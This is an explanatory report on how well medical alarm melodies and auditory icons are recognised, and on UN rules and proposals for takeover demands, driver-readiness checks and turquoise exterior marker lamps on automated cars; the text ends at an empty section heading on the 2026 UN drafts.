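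Visual signals repeat the alarm sound's message. In *User-Centered Redesign of Monitoring Alarms*, Hunn, Nöthiger and colleagues (2025) studied Philips monitors that show high-priority alarms in red, medium in yellow and low in blue, with a text label. The IEC standard (2006) also has clauses on switching off and resetting alarm signals, and a binding annex of symbols for marking equipment.

The melodies also indicated the cause of the alarm. The standard has one general alarm and seven for particular problems: heart and circulation, artificial perfusion (pumping blood by machine), oxygen, ventilation, temperature, drug administration and loss of power. Each had its own melody, which was supposed to suggest its meaning. For example, the temperature alarm went up the scale, and the ventilation alarm rose and fell like breathing.

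Tunes have some advantages over spoken warnings. *Re-Sounding Alarms* points out that they work in any language, carry across a ward, and let staff follow what is happening without alarming patients who might understand a spoken message. If every manufacturer used the same tunes, a nurse who moved to another hospital would already know them.

### Why people mixed up the melodies

The melodies differed mainly in pitch. All the high-priority ones had five notes with the same rhythm, speed and tone quality. The temperature alarm was C–D–E, F–G and the drug alarm was C–D–G, C–D, so the first two notes didn't help to tell them apart.

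Wee and Penelope Sanderson of the University of Queensland tested the melodies on students and then on practising nurses. Participants learned the sounds over two days and also identified them while doing another task. Some received the memory aids meant to link each tune to its meaning. Wee found that accuracy was poor in both groups and that neither the memory aids nor medical knowledge improved it. Musical training made a large difference, but a hospital can't assume that its nurses have had any.

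When people heard a melody, they could usually rule out most of the alternatives but had to guess between two or three with similar shapes. In a later experiment, Wee redesigned one of the most often confused melodies to be as different from the others as the standard allowed. Participants still did no better than in the earlier experiments once the analysis accounted for musical training. The standard's rules left too little room for a distinctive tune, so replacing a few notes would probably not have prevented the confusion.

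Sanderson's *Auditory Displays in Healthcare*, a 2006 article in UXPA's magazine for usability specialists, reports that hardly anyone identified the alarm melodies perfectly, even after two solid practice sessions. Nurses seemed to learn them more slowly than university students did. Sanderson argued that if all alarms sound the same, staff turn round to check which one it is, but if the sounds differ, a nurse may confidently mistake an oxygen alarm for a temperature alarm and not look. A common signal that staff half recognise could therefore be worse than one that only prompts them to check the screen.

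### Sounds that resemble their meaning

An auditory icon is an everyday sound that suggests what it stands for, such as a drumbeat for the heart or a rattling pillbox for drugs. *The recognizability and localizability of auditory alarms* (Edworthy, Reid et al., 2017) compared icons with the melodies and three other designs. One design added a short sound, now usually called a pointer, to each icon to mark it as an alarm. Another copied the rhythm of the alarms' English names ("car-di-o-vas-cu-lar"), and the last used simple effects that a cheap loudspeaker could reproduce, such as a falling pitch for loss of power.

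In the recognition test, 194 people each learned one set of ten sounds through headphones. A computer played every sound once with its name. It then played the sounds in random order for ten rounds, and participants chose from ten names on the screen. They had up to three tries at each sound, but only the first answer counted. Guessing would have been right about 10% of the time.

People who heard the icons were right about 80% of the time in the first round. The melodies did worst overall, and each one except the general alarm scored below every sound in the other four sets.

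The researchers also tested whether people could tell where a sound came from, which matters to a nurse in a room with several beds. A separate group of 124 people each sat inside a ring of eight loudspeakers and, after each sound, touched the circle on a tablet that matched the loudspeaker they thought had played it. Each person did this 192 times and could turn their head but not stand up. Sounds with more overtones were easier to locate, although the type of sound made less difference here than in the recognition test. Participants were least accurate with sounds from behind them.

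| Set of sounds | Recognition | Finding the source |
|---|---|---|
| Icons, with or without a pointer | Best, about 80% in the first round | More accurate and faster |
| Simple effects for cheap loudspeakers | Next best | Less accurate and slower |
| Rhythms of English words | Better than the melodies | More accurate and faster |
| IEC melodies | Worst | Less accurate and slower |

About half of the participants were 21 or younger, and they had no clinical training. Older clinicians may hear high-pitched sounds less well, and intensive-care units are noisier than the quiet room used in the test. *Auditory icon alarms are more accurately and quickly identified* (2018) addressed some of these limitations by testing 20 anaesthesia providers in a simulated clinical setting. Those who heard icons identified the alarms faster and more accurately than those who heard the melodies.

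Everyday sounds also have weaknesses as alarms. Wee cites earlier criticism that simulated breathing could be mistaken for a real patient's and that ordinary noise can drown out natural sounds. The pointer should reduce both problems. *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy* describes auditory icons as effective but hard to make intuitive. A rattling pillbox may also mean less to someone who has only taken pills from a blister pack.

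### Fifteen years from the first tests to the amendment

Edworthy and colleagues date the standard's first publication to 2006, but Wee cites a version from August 2003. The earlier date matters because Wee and Sanderson presented their first results at a conference in Rome in September 2005, before the 2006 edition. That edition kept the melodies. Frank Block, who helped design the melodies, wrote in 2008 that they needed replacing. The 2012 revision also kept them, changing only fine details such as how long a pulse could take to reach full volume.

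The experiments that led to a change were run by researchers who had access to the committee. Judy Edworthy, a psychologist at Plymouth University, joined the alarms committee of the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American body that works on the same standard, and AAMI paid for the 2017 study. She and her colleagues presented their results to the international working group in April 2016, before publishing them. The group chose the icons with the pointer and listed the further tests it wanted before recommending them.

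In December 2018, AAMI's *Alarm Sounds Review* (2018) put the final recordings online with the third committee draft, which was open for comments until 1 February 2019. It invited companies and institutions to propose their own tests. IEC (2020) published the amendment on 22 July 2020, almost 15 years after the Rome conference and about 17 years after the version that Wee cites. The European edition followed in 2021.

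The amended standard recommends the icons over the older tones and has an annex on validating the icons. Whether it still includes the melodies is unclear. Mallory, a company that sells alarm buzzers, states in *IEC 60601-1-8 AMD2 (2020) Medical Applications* that the amendment removed the melodies but still allows the earlier general tones. However, a contents list of the amended text still includes an annex headed "Reserved melodies".

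The committee ruled out speech, although spoken alarms can outperform icons. Edworthy, Talbot and Martin (2025), in *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios*, give three reasons: a global standard might have had to impose a language, probably English; speech was technically difficult to reproduce at the time; and patients and visitors would have understood every alarm. The last reason applies at least partly to icons as well, since most people in the 2017 experiment learned them after one hearing, and a patient who spends a week on a ward may well learn them too.

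### What hospitals use now

The new sounds are still rare in hospitals. Edworthy and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that uptake "appears slow". In November 2025, Hunn and colleagues wrote that neither icons nor voice alerts were yet in use in clinical patient monitoring. Compliance with the standard is voluntary, though manufacturers usually want to claim it.

Few hospitals seem to have used the melodies to tell one problem from another. According to Edworthy and colleagues, devices in practice play the same general alarm for breathing, oxygen and heart problems. This probably limited the harm from confusing the melodies, but it also meant that hospitals never got the benefit the committee had designed the melodies to provide.

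The 2025 experiment supports the icons, but it took place online, not in a hospital. Its 83 volunteers, whose average age was 20, watched a stream of letters for repeats while three kinds of alarm interrupted them. In a scenario with 12 alarms, volunteers who heard icons identified 10.5 to 10.9 on average, depending on how the researchers had labelled the sounds, compared with 9.5 to 9.7 for those who heard tones. The icon group also answered faster, in about 2.9 seconds compared with 3.4 to 3.8. The tones were new variations on the general alarm, so the experiment did not retest the original melodies.

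Edworthy led the research behind the 2020 sounds and now represents the UK on the committee preparing the next edition. A trial on a working ward by an independent group would be more convincing, though her involvement doesn't invalidate the existing results.

The closest thing to a hospital trial tested softer tones rather than icons. Philips had softened the tones on its patient monitors, and University Hospital Zurich installed the new version in its operating rooms in April 2024. Hunn and colleagues tested 77 anaesthesia staff before the change and again after at least four months with the new sounds. Staff heard nine alarms on a laptop and had to give the priority of each.

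| Alarm priority | Correct with old tones | Correct with softened tones |
|---|---|---|
| High | 81.4% | 89.0% |
| Medium | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| Low | 95.2% | 87.5% |

People often mistook the new medium-priority alarms for low-priority ones, but 71% preferred the softened sounds. Preference was evidently a poor indicator of how well staff understood the alarms, even among those who had worked with them for months.

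Manufacturers also have reason to stay with tones because customers expect a medical alarm to beep, even though many devices now have loudspeakers good enough to play natural sounds. Edworthy and colleagues trace the spread of tonal alarms partly to the standard, which used to recommend nothing else. The committee standardised the melodies early, which probably helped create the habits that now slow the move to other sounds.

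### Whether the committee should have tested first

The committee had good reasons to want a common set early. Clinicians were already failing to recognise many alarms, and an earlier attempt to agree on a set had failed. In 1986, researchers had proposed six sounds with distinct rhythms, which interested parties could hear and comment on by phoning a special line. But American and international standards bodies could not agree on alarm tones, as Wee recounts. Further research could have prolonged the use of incompatible alarms, and a committee can revise a poor standard later.

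This argument works fairly well for the priority signals. In the 2017 experiment, people recognised the medium-priority alarm 95% of the time and the low-priority one 82% of the time. Those sounds differed little between the five sets, so the standard's simple patterns seem to have been a good choice.

The melodies are much harder to defend. UXPA's article argues that simple user tests would have revealed the slow learning and persistent confusions. The 2017 recognition test took each participant no more than an hour, which is little time for testing sounds meant for equipment all over the world. The poor loudspeakers of the time only partly excuse the melodies, because participants also recognized the set designed for cheap loudspeakers better than the melodies.

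The old rules also discouraged makers from testing the sounds themselves. Har-El, a website with guidance on device usability, quotes the standard as waiving usability validation for sets of alarm sounds that followed its tables or the melody annex. A company could therefore use the untested melodies without checking whether nurses understood them.

The amended standard handles this better. Manufacturers can use their own sounds and still claim compliance if they show that those sounds outperform the recommended ones on the standard's measures. The recommended sounds are a design requirement, with a functional requirement as the alternative. The drawback is that different manufacturers could again end up with different sounds.

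The committee could probably have compromised from the start by setting the priority patterns in the International Standard and putting the melodies in a Technical Specification, which has less authority. Fewer manufacturers might then have adopted the melodies, but this would have mattered little because the melodies performed poorly.

### Too many alarms

Better sounds don't reduce the number of alarms. *Alarm Management Competence in Clinical Nursing Practice* reports that each patient in adult intensive care may set off about 820 alarms a day, or one every 105 seconds. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, cites estimates that as many as 85 to 99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant. If both figures held on the same ward, only about 8 to 123 of the 820 would be real and clinically significant. A nurse who hears an auditory icon might know at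 once that the monitor has detected low oxygen, but not whether the patient is short of oxygen or the sensor has slipped off a finger.

Staff who hear too many alarms become less sensitive to them and may respond late or not at all, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In one observational study that Wee describes, anaesthetists ignored 48% of audible alarms. Ignoring them was often reasonable because many needed no action, but it makes important alarms easier to miss.

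Distinct sounds should help with part of the problem by making it easier to tell which device is sounding and where it is. A nurse quoted in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* complained that new monitors sounded exactly like the ward's infusion pumps. Another, in *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*, recalled being unable to tell which bed an alarm came from. Edworthy (2023) writes that auditory icons are easier to locate and tell apart when several alarms sound together.

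Hospitals also need fewer alarms. *Evaluation of the Characteristics and Machine Learning-Based Identification Accuracy* cites a 2017 survey of incidents and near-misses linked to alarm problems, in which the alarm had sounded in about 40% of cases. Thorough daily equipment checks can prevent many of the technical alarms caused by loose electrodes and lost signals. High-priority alarms for sudden changes in a patient's condition are harder to cut, because some of them are the ones staff most need to hear.

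## Taking back control of an automated car

A person in a self-driving car may have to respond to only one alarm on the whole journey, the demand to take over. They may have been watching a film for an hour and have only seconds to work out what is happening on the road. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, sets the rules for this handover. The rules cover much of what the car must do but very little of what its controls and warnings should look like.

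### Watching the road or watching a film

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which can steer, brake and accelerate but still need a driver to watch the road. According to the European Commission's edition of the text, the driver remains fully responsible for controlling the car while using one. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which do all the driving within stated conditions, so drivers can do something else until the car signals them to take over.

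Assistance systems and automated systems can be hard to tell apart from the driver's seat. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) describes amendments to Regulation 171 that were due for a vote in June 2026. They cover assistance systems that start manoeuvres by themselves on a highway without requiring the driver to hold the wheel. Two drivers could then both have their hands off the wheel while their cars change lane, but one would have to watch the traffic while the other was free to read. A clear status signal matters at least as much here as a good override, because a driver who mistakes an assistance system for an automated one may start reading and leave the car unsupervised.

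### The demand to take over

Regulation 157 has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. Amendments adopted in 2022 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on changing lanes (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, 2022).

According to the regulation's introduction, in a copy hosted by the automotive information service MarkLines, the system has to manage every situation while it is active, including its own failures, but the driver can override it at any time. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand and must immediately suspend any on-board display that the driver was using for something other than driving. If the driver does not respond properly, the car must be able to stop itself, which is called a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

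These are functional requirements. A carmaker has to interrupt the film, but the introduction doesn't specify what the driver sees instead. The rule on displays covers only those built into the car, so someone watching a film on a phone depends on the warning alone.

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h, or about 36 metres a second, when it issues a takeover demand, and the driver is asleep. The car waits ten seconds and then brakes steadily at 3 m/s². These figures are illustrative.

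| Time since the demand | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The car demands a takeover and stops the film | 0 m |
| 10 s | The driver has not responded, so the car starts to brake | 361 m |
| 22 s | The car comes to rest | 578 m |

No single waiting time suits both a planned handover and a sensor failure. A longer wait gives the driver more time, but the car has to keep driving safely until the driver takes over. That is fairly easy when the car is nearing the end of a stretch of road where it can operate, because it can request a takeover early. It is much harder after a sensor fails, since the car may not be fit to drive another 361 metres.

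A time limit is also a poor measure of whether the driver is ready. Somebody might grab the wheel within two seconds without noticing the lorry alongside, while a slower driver who checks the mirrors first may be safer. To assess a handover, the car needs to monitor what the driver is looking at and doing, as well as how long they take.

Under Regulation 157, countries keep their own rules on what drivers may do while the system is active, according to the original text reproduced by Lexploria. One country could therefore let drivers watch films while its neighbour forbids it. Crossing a border can also raise questions about switching the system on. In September 2026, GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated vehicles, adopted amendments clarifying the conditions for activation across several territories, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which indexes the UN's vehicle documents.

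### The same rules under two treaties

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted a broader set of rules for automated driving systems. They cover both systems that need a person to take over when asked and systems that do not. The rules exist as two texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, one under each of the two vehicle treaties, so that countries with type approval and countries with self-certification can both use them.

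Regulation 185 is for places with type approval, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, while Global Technical Regulation 26 is open to the United States, Canada and China, which are not parties to the 1958 treaty, according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. More than half of the treaty's 62 parties voted on Regulation 185, and all of those voting supported it, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Thirteen countries voted for Global Technical Regulation 26. Only Regulation 185 brings mutual recognition of approvals.

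Regulation 185 is not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and they have until the end of January 2027 to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, but under the treaty procedure Regulation 185 cannot take effect that soon.

Cars built under the two texts may differ even if the texts start out the same. China is drafting mandatory national standards that build on the global text, with more detailed technical requirements and stronger requirements for user training and information, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, could still decide against adopting the text, in which case the United States would have to give WP.29 written notice of the reason,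 according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). NHTSA has also begun to update its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on the human–machine interface, and is taking comments until July 2027.

### What the car has to tell its user

Both texts rely more on the maker's safety management and on monitoring cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative told WP.29 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026)). The maker has to present a safety case, a documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. For an interface, the maker probably has to show that users understand it, whatever it looks like.

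The requirement on status information works in the same way. While the system is driving, it has to keep giving the user enough information to take over. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, joined the Netherlands and Britain in proposing guidance on how a maker could do this. GlobalAutoRegs summarises their examples as ambient lighting, warning lamps and a change in the dashboard's colour. One maker could turn the dashboard blue when the car is driving itself, and another could light a small lamp beside the speedometer. Somebody who owns the first car and hires the second might see that the dashboard has not changed colour and conclude that they were driving.

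The European train display avoids this problem by giving each mode a numbered symbol in a fixed place. Train drivers are also trained on their equipment, whereas a hire-car customer may get only a quick explanation in a car park. The case for a design requirement is therefore stronger for cars than for trains, at least for the few signals that show who is driving. The argument against it is that carmakers have little experience of how people use these systems, so the first agreed signal might be a poor one, as the medical melodies were.

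Testing on ordinary users should catch some poor designs. The European Commission proposed guidance that makers test with people whose behaviour and skills reflect those of the expected users, not only with engineers. It also encouraged makers to explain how they chose the number of participants. This is more than the medical committee did before it adopted its melodies. But each maker would be testing its own interface, so the tests could miss a driver who does well with each interface separately but confuses one with another.

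Some of the requirements may be hard to check. Britain compared the requirements in Regulation 185 with the section on how authorities assess them, and found items in each that had no match in the other.

### Vehicles that can drive without a standby driver

In the UN texts, a fallback user is a person who must be ready to take over. Some systems do not need one, and some vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. At the same June session, WP.29 amended about 90 regulations so that they still make sense for vehicles without driver's controls.

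If such a vehicle meets a problem it cannot handle, it has to reach a safe state without help, which the UN calls a mitigated risk condition. Canada has proposed adding three examples to the text: stopped in a lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space. Stopping in a lane is the worst of these on a fast road, but a car with a serious fault may be unable to go any further. Canada would also require the system to select a condition and try to reach it, so stopping wherever the fault occurs would not automatically be enough.

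What should happen after an automated vehicle stops itself is unsettled. A British paper lists reasons for such a stop, including a collision, a fault, a command from a remote operator or a user who fails to take over, and asks whether the automated feature should then be switched off. The rule is simple for factory machines, where someone must release the emergency stop and then give a separate start command. But a robotaxi may have nobody on board who can judge whether it is safe to continue, and leaving it there until an employee arrives could block the road.

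People may also need to know afterwards who was driving, for example after a crash. For vehicles with manual controls, draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would make records of when someone switched the feature on or off available on the vehicle's display. It would also let people retrieve the stored data through an electronic interface that follows a published standard. An investigator could then use similar equipment to read data from different makes of car, even though their dashboards had shown drivers different signals.

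### Disputes over the handover

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC thought the adopted rules on handing control back to a person needed more work. In late September and early October 2026, they submitted amendments to the informal working group that had drafted both texts. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the problems they identified and the changes they wanted.

| Subject | Problem or present rule | Change sought |
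|---|---|---|
| Start of a handover | The text does not clearly say when a handover begun by the system starts | An advance notice to get ready would not count as the start |
| A user's request to take over | The text could seem to require a handover whenever the user asks | A system that needs no fallback user would start one only if it judged the person available to drive |
| Evidence that the user is ready | Contact with the steering wheel, and eyes on the relevant area | A position from which the user can operate the controls, and an appropriate response; the user's eyes could be on several relevant areas instead of one |
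| Too little time | The system may start a handover that the user cannot safely complete | The vehicle would go to a safe state instead |
| Films and other activities | The texts lack a rule like the one in Regulation 157 | The car would suspend activities that it allows only while driving itself |

The wording of the requirement for evidence of readiness is disputed. In May, the drafters changed it from looking at "a" relevant area to looking at "the" relevant area. They proposed guidance that divides this area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display, and under which one zone may be enough in some situations. The September proposal would let the user look at several relevant areas. A user who checks the mirrors before taking over beside a lorry would then not count as inattentive for looking away from the windscreen.

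The five would also require a visual warning and at least one other kind, either a sound or something the user can feel, such as a vibrating seat. The warnings would continue until the handover finished or the system cancelled it. They would become stronger or more frequent if the user had not begun to respond within the expected time, and ease off once the user started to re-engage with enough time left. An urgent demand would always include something the user could feel, which should help a person who is wearing headphones or looking down. Makers could still choose which lights, sounds and vibrations to use.

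Control would then pass gradually. As the person started to steer or brake, the system would reduce its own steering and braking, but it could increase them again if the car began to respond unsafely. If the person was still not ready when the time ran out, the car would go to a safe state if the system had begun the handover, but the system could carry on driving if the person had asked to take over. In both cases, the system would have to tell the person promptly that the handover had ended and why.

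A gradual handover should protect people from their own first reaction. Someone woken by an alarm may jerk the wheel, and at motorway speed a small jerk can put the car in the next lane. But the person may be steering sharply to avoid a hazard that the system has not detected, and a system that treats the movement as a mistake would make the hazard harder to avoid.

Letting the car decline a request for control raises a similar difficulty. It would be reckless to hand over the controls to a drunk passenger in the driver's seat because they pressed a button. But if the system wrongly judges a sober passenger unavailable, they cannot take over from a car that may be driving badly. Regulation 157 describes the driver as able to override the system at any time, which makes sense when the law expects a driver to be there. For a vehicle that does not need a driver, a stop is probably a better control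 to offer everyone on board than a handover, because a drunk passenger can ask the car to pull over without having to drive it.

### What governments postponed

When the drafters finished the two texts in spring 2026, they listed subjects they had left out, including remote assistance and signals to people outside the vehicle. They also listed existing provisions to amend, including those on deactivation and on the change from automated driving to driver assistance. That change could be particularly confusing because the car might stop driving itself but continue to steer, and a person who felt no difference in the wheel would then be responsible for watching the road.

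Remote assistance first needs clearer terms. Britain has suggested four categories:

- remote termination, which disables the automated features until someone lifts the order
- remote fleet management, in which staff observe the vehicle without driving it
- remote assistance, in which they give the system information while it continues to drive
- remote driving, in which a person elsewhere does the driving.

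Anyone designing an override needs to distinguish between these kinds of remote intervention. Remote termination stops the car, and remote driving replaces the automated system with a person. Remote assistance may do neither, because an employee could confirm that a lane is open while the system still controls how the car uses it. Britain wanted governments to agree on the definitions before considering new requirements, including what a vehicle should do if expected help does not arrive.

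External signals are a different problem because the people who need to read them have not chosen the car and may never have seen its manual. WP.29's lighting experts are working separately on a lamp to show that a vehicle is driving itself. The list for the second phase also includes "HMI commonality", meaning how far the human–machine interfaces of different vehicles should match. Of all the postponed items, this is the most closely related to whether a person who has learned to take over one maker's car could take over another's.

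The working group's proposed terms of reference may make that harder to achieve. They call for decisions by consensus and for performance-based, technology-neutral rules. A requirement that users recognise within a second whether they or the car is driving would fit these terms easily, but it would be harder to justify requiring every dashboard to turn the same colour. Because decisions would need consensus, a single determined government could probably hold up such a rule.

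In May 2026, the working group asked GRVA for a three-year extension, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). GRVA adopted revised terms of reference for the second phase in September. A request to WP.29 for authority to amend both texts followed, in time for its session of 16–20 November. Under that request, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, there would be at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029.

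The agenda in GlobalAutoRegs for the successor group's first session, in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, suggests that WP.29 let the work go ahead, although it does not record the decision. It includes user safety, the assessment of interfaces, and the change from automated driving to driver assistance. Even if the group keeps to its timetable, governments would still have to adopt the final drafts after January 2029, and makers would then need time to change their cars. Many of the first vehicles built under Regulation 185 will probably reach the road with each maker's own way of showing whether the person or the car is driving.

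## A lamp to show that a car is driving itself

People outside an automated car cannot see its dashboard. A police officer who passes a driver reading a newspaper on the motorway can't tell whether the driver is breaking the law or using the car as its maker intended. A lamp on the outside could show that the car is driving itself, and governments have come closer to agreeing on this lamp than on any signal inside the car. Most proposals make it turquoise, but they differ on whether cars must have it, where it goes, and whether a country may forbid it.

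The idea of an external lamp predates the choice of turquoise. In *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith recalls that Nevada debated an external signal in 2011 while it was writing rules for automated driving. Bruce Breslow, then head of the state's motor vehicle department, called it the "Bresbulb". The UN's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1), which deals with traffic rules while WP.29 deals with vehicles, has since recommended that highly automated vehicles tell other road users their status and intentions.

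### Why turquoise

Most of the obvious colours already have a meaning on the road. Brake lamps are red, turn signals are amber, headlamps are white, and emergency vehicles flash blue or red. The US regulator, NHTSA, gave this as its reason for choosing cyan when it proposed rules for the lamp in October 2026, according to Infobae's *Carros autónomos podrían ser identificados por el color de su luz* (2026). (Different documents call the colour turquoise, cyan or blue-green.)

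The choice goes back to SAE J3134, a voluntary recommended practice from the engineering body SAE International that covers the use, performance, installation, activation and switching of the lamps. SAE first issued it in May 2019 and published the current version, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), in December 2025. NHTSA cites J3134 for studies by manufacturers and research centres, which found that other drivers recognise an automated car more easily if the lamp's colour has no other use.

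Mercedes-Benz, the first carmaker to get approval for the lamps in the United States, gave similar reasons in a press release published by Automotive World, *Mercedes-Benz receives approvals for turquoise-coloured automated driving marker lights*. The company argued that people notice turquoise quickly and are unlikely to confuse it with traffic lights or emergency lighting. It also said that "numerous test studies" had found turquoise the best colour for the purpose, but did not describe the studies.

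A colour with no existing meaning is unlikely to be confused with another signal, but people won't know what it means until they are taught. A new medical alarm can use the sound of a heartbeat to suggest its meaning, whereas nothing about turquoise suggests that a computer is driving. Mercedes seems to accept this at least partly. SlashGear's *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars* reports that NHTSA cites the company's view that the lamps will be useful if the public learns what they mean before they become common.

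### The first approvals

Mercedes obtained permits from California and Nevada at the end of 2023 covering cars with Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system. On SAE's scale, Level 2 is driver assistance, Level 3 is automated driving that may need a person to take over, and Levels 4 and 5 need nobody on standby.

California allowed the lamps only on test cars, which had them in the front and rear lights and in both outside mirrors. Nevada's permit covers production cars of the 2026 model year and lasts until the legislature changes the law, according to Just Auto. Interia's *Rewolucja w oświetleniu aut. Nowy kolor oficjalnie dopuszczony przepisami* reports that in Germany, the Stuttgart regional authority approved nationwide tests until July 2028.

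Mercedes did more than any other company to get the lamp onto public roads. According to Infobae, it has since discontinued Drive Pilot, the feature the lamp was meant to signal, in favour of a Level 2 system.

### Whether the lamp helps other road users

Mercedes tested the lamps with five cars on California's roads between 2023 and 2025, and also ran tests in Germany. *ADS Marker Lamps*, the company's paper on the tests, reports that switching the lamps on did not impede traffic or cause unnecessary risk to other road users. The company's customer studies found strong interest. However, five cars are far too few to reveal a change in the crash rate, and Mercedes wanted regulators to allow the lamps it was testing.

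Surveys suggest that drivers want the lamp. Japan asked drivers at home and in the United States, Britain and Germany whether automated cars needed one, and presented the results to the UN's lighting experts in April 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS vehicle marker lamps* (2025). NHTSA cites an international survey, possibly the same one, in which more than 80% of drivers said they would like a marker lamp to identify automated vehicles (Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) summarises the proposal). This is fairly weak evidence for the lamp, because people may prefer a signal without understanding it better. The anaesthesia staff in Zurich preferred their softened alarms but understood some of them less well.

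China's survey is more informative because it also covered how people would behave. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), 83.6% of the 4,865 respondents in 26 provinces supported fitting the lamps, but only 26.1% would accept a higher price for the car. Among pedestrians, 72.3% hesitated when they saw an automated vehicle. In the other groups, 64.0% of drivers agreed that they would change lanes to avoid one, and 78.1% of cyclists that they would slow down.

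A cyclist who slows down is probably safer. But if most drivers change lanes whenever they see turquoise, the lamp could cause collisions however well the automated car drives. Mercedes saw no such disruption in its road tests. That doesn't contradict the Chinese survey answers, because few people in California would have known what the lamps meant, and people often act differently in traffic than they say they would in a survey.

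South Korea has experimented with signals that carry more information. In a national project that ran from 2021 to 2026, researchers gave vehicles displays and projected messages onto the road. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Positive responses to projection combined with a display | 77.7% |
| Trust in automated vehicles | Rose from 24.0% to 41.5% |
| Perception that they are safe | Rose from 21.6% to 37.3% |
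| Time pedestrians took to decide whether to cross | Fell by 3.64 seconds with projected messages |
| Pedestrians who decided to cross when told the car would yield | 100% |
| Rating of cyan text messages | 3.9 to 4.2 out of 5, better than symbols |

A plain lamp would probably not have the same effect on crossing times, because it shows that the car is driving itself but not what it is about to do. Messages that show what the car will do have drawbacks too. Written ones only help people who can read the language, and a pedestrian who always crosses when one car signals that it will yield may walk in front of another that has given no such signal.

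### Who gains from the marking

The police have the clearest use for the lamp. If a country lets drivers watch films while a Level 3 system is on, an officer needs to know whether it is on before stopping a driver for watching one. A proposal by NTSEL, a Japanese government laboratory for traffic safety, also lists smoother passage for emergency vehicles, easier traffic management and greater public acceptance. NHTSA sees a benefit for first responders dealing with an automated vehicle.

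But a lamp could also encourage other drivers to take advantage of automated cars. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* quotes Maxim Vovenko, a member of the public who commented on NHTSA's proposal. He warned that drivers who expect an automated car to avoid every collision may cut in front of it, force it to give way, or brake sharply ahead of it. This seems plausible, but it is a prediction. The lamp would make little difference to robotaxis that people can already recognise by their roof sensors, but it would matter more for a privately owned car that looks like any other.

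Another argument against the lamp is that it is unnecessary. If an automated car obeys the traffic rules and signals its turns, the driver behind it has no more need to know who is steering than to know a human driver's age. This is a good argument against asking ordinary road users to learn a new colour, but a weaker one against a lamp for the police. The case for the lamp is therefore strongest for cars in which the person behind the wheel is only sometimes responsible for watching the road.

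### Turquoise lamps on cars that only assist the driver

The lamp is useful to the police only if cars that need an attentive driver never show it. Smith found turquoise lamps on several cars from more than one manufacturer, on display in a shopping mall in China. The lamps were beside the headlights, along a bumper and on the door mirrors. All of these cars had Level 2 features, so their drivers would have to watch the road constantly.

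At least one Chinese developer puts similar lamps on robotaxis that do drive themselves. Smith did not know whether those lamps stay lit when a person is driving, which would be misleading in the same way.

Suppose one in five of the cars showing turquoise lamps has only driver assistance. If drivers of both kinds of car were equally likely to fall asleep, an officer who saw a sleeping driver in one of these cars and did not intervene would be wrong about one time in five. To be sure, the officer would have to stop every such car, just as if there were no lamps. Smith describes the answer such a lamp would give as "maybe no but also maybe yes".

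Smith saw few of these lamps on public roads and doubts that the public yet connects turquoise with automated driving. The harm is therefore mostly still to come, and is easier to prevent now. Smith asks regulators to watch for the colour on new, imported and retrofitted vehicles. Existing law may already help. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 prohibits marketing likely to confuse people about what a vehicle can do by itself, and the US lighting standard bans extra lamps that make the required ones less effective.

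Driving Vision News reports that a 2023 Chinese draft standard for signalling lamps included a turquoise lamp, but that the final text, published as part of a set of 2024 standards, left it out while experts sought a consensus. China's separate standard on installing lamps, GB 4785-2019, allows only white, red, yellow and amber lamps on the outside of a vehicle. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China’s MIIT bars automakers from offering blue ADAS indicator lamps* cites reports that the industry ministry, MIIT, was likely to stop carmakers from offering blue lamps for driver assistance.

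Manufacturers were putting blue-green lamps on cars, so removing the lamp from the 2024 standard did not keep the colour free for later use. In October 2026, MIIT proposed a revision of GB 4785 that would link the colour to automated driving. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), the revision includes blue-green lamps for vehicles with systems at Level 3 or above and requirements on when they light up. MIIT is taking comments until 19 December.

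### The UN drafts of 2026

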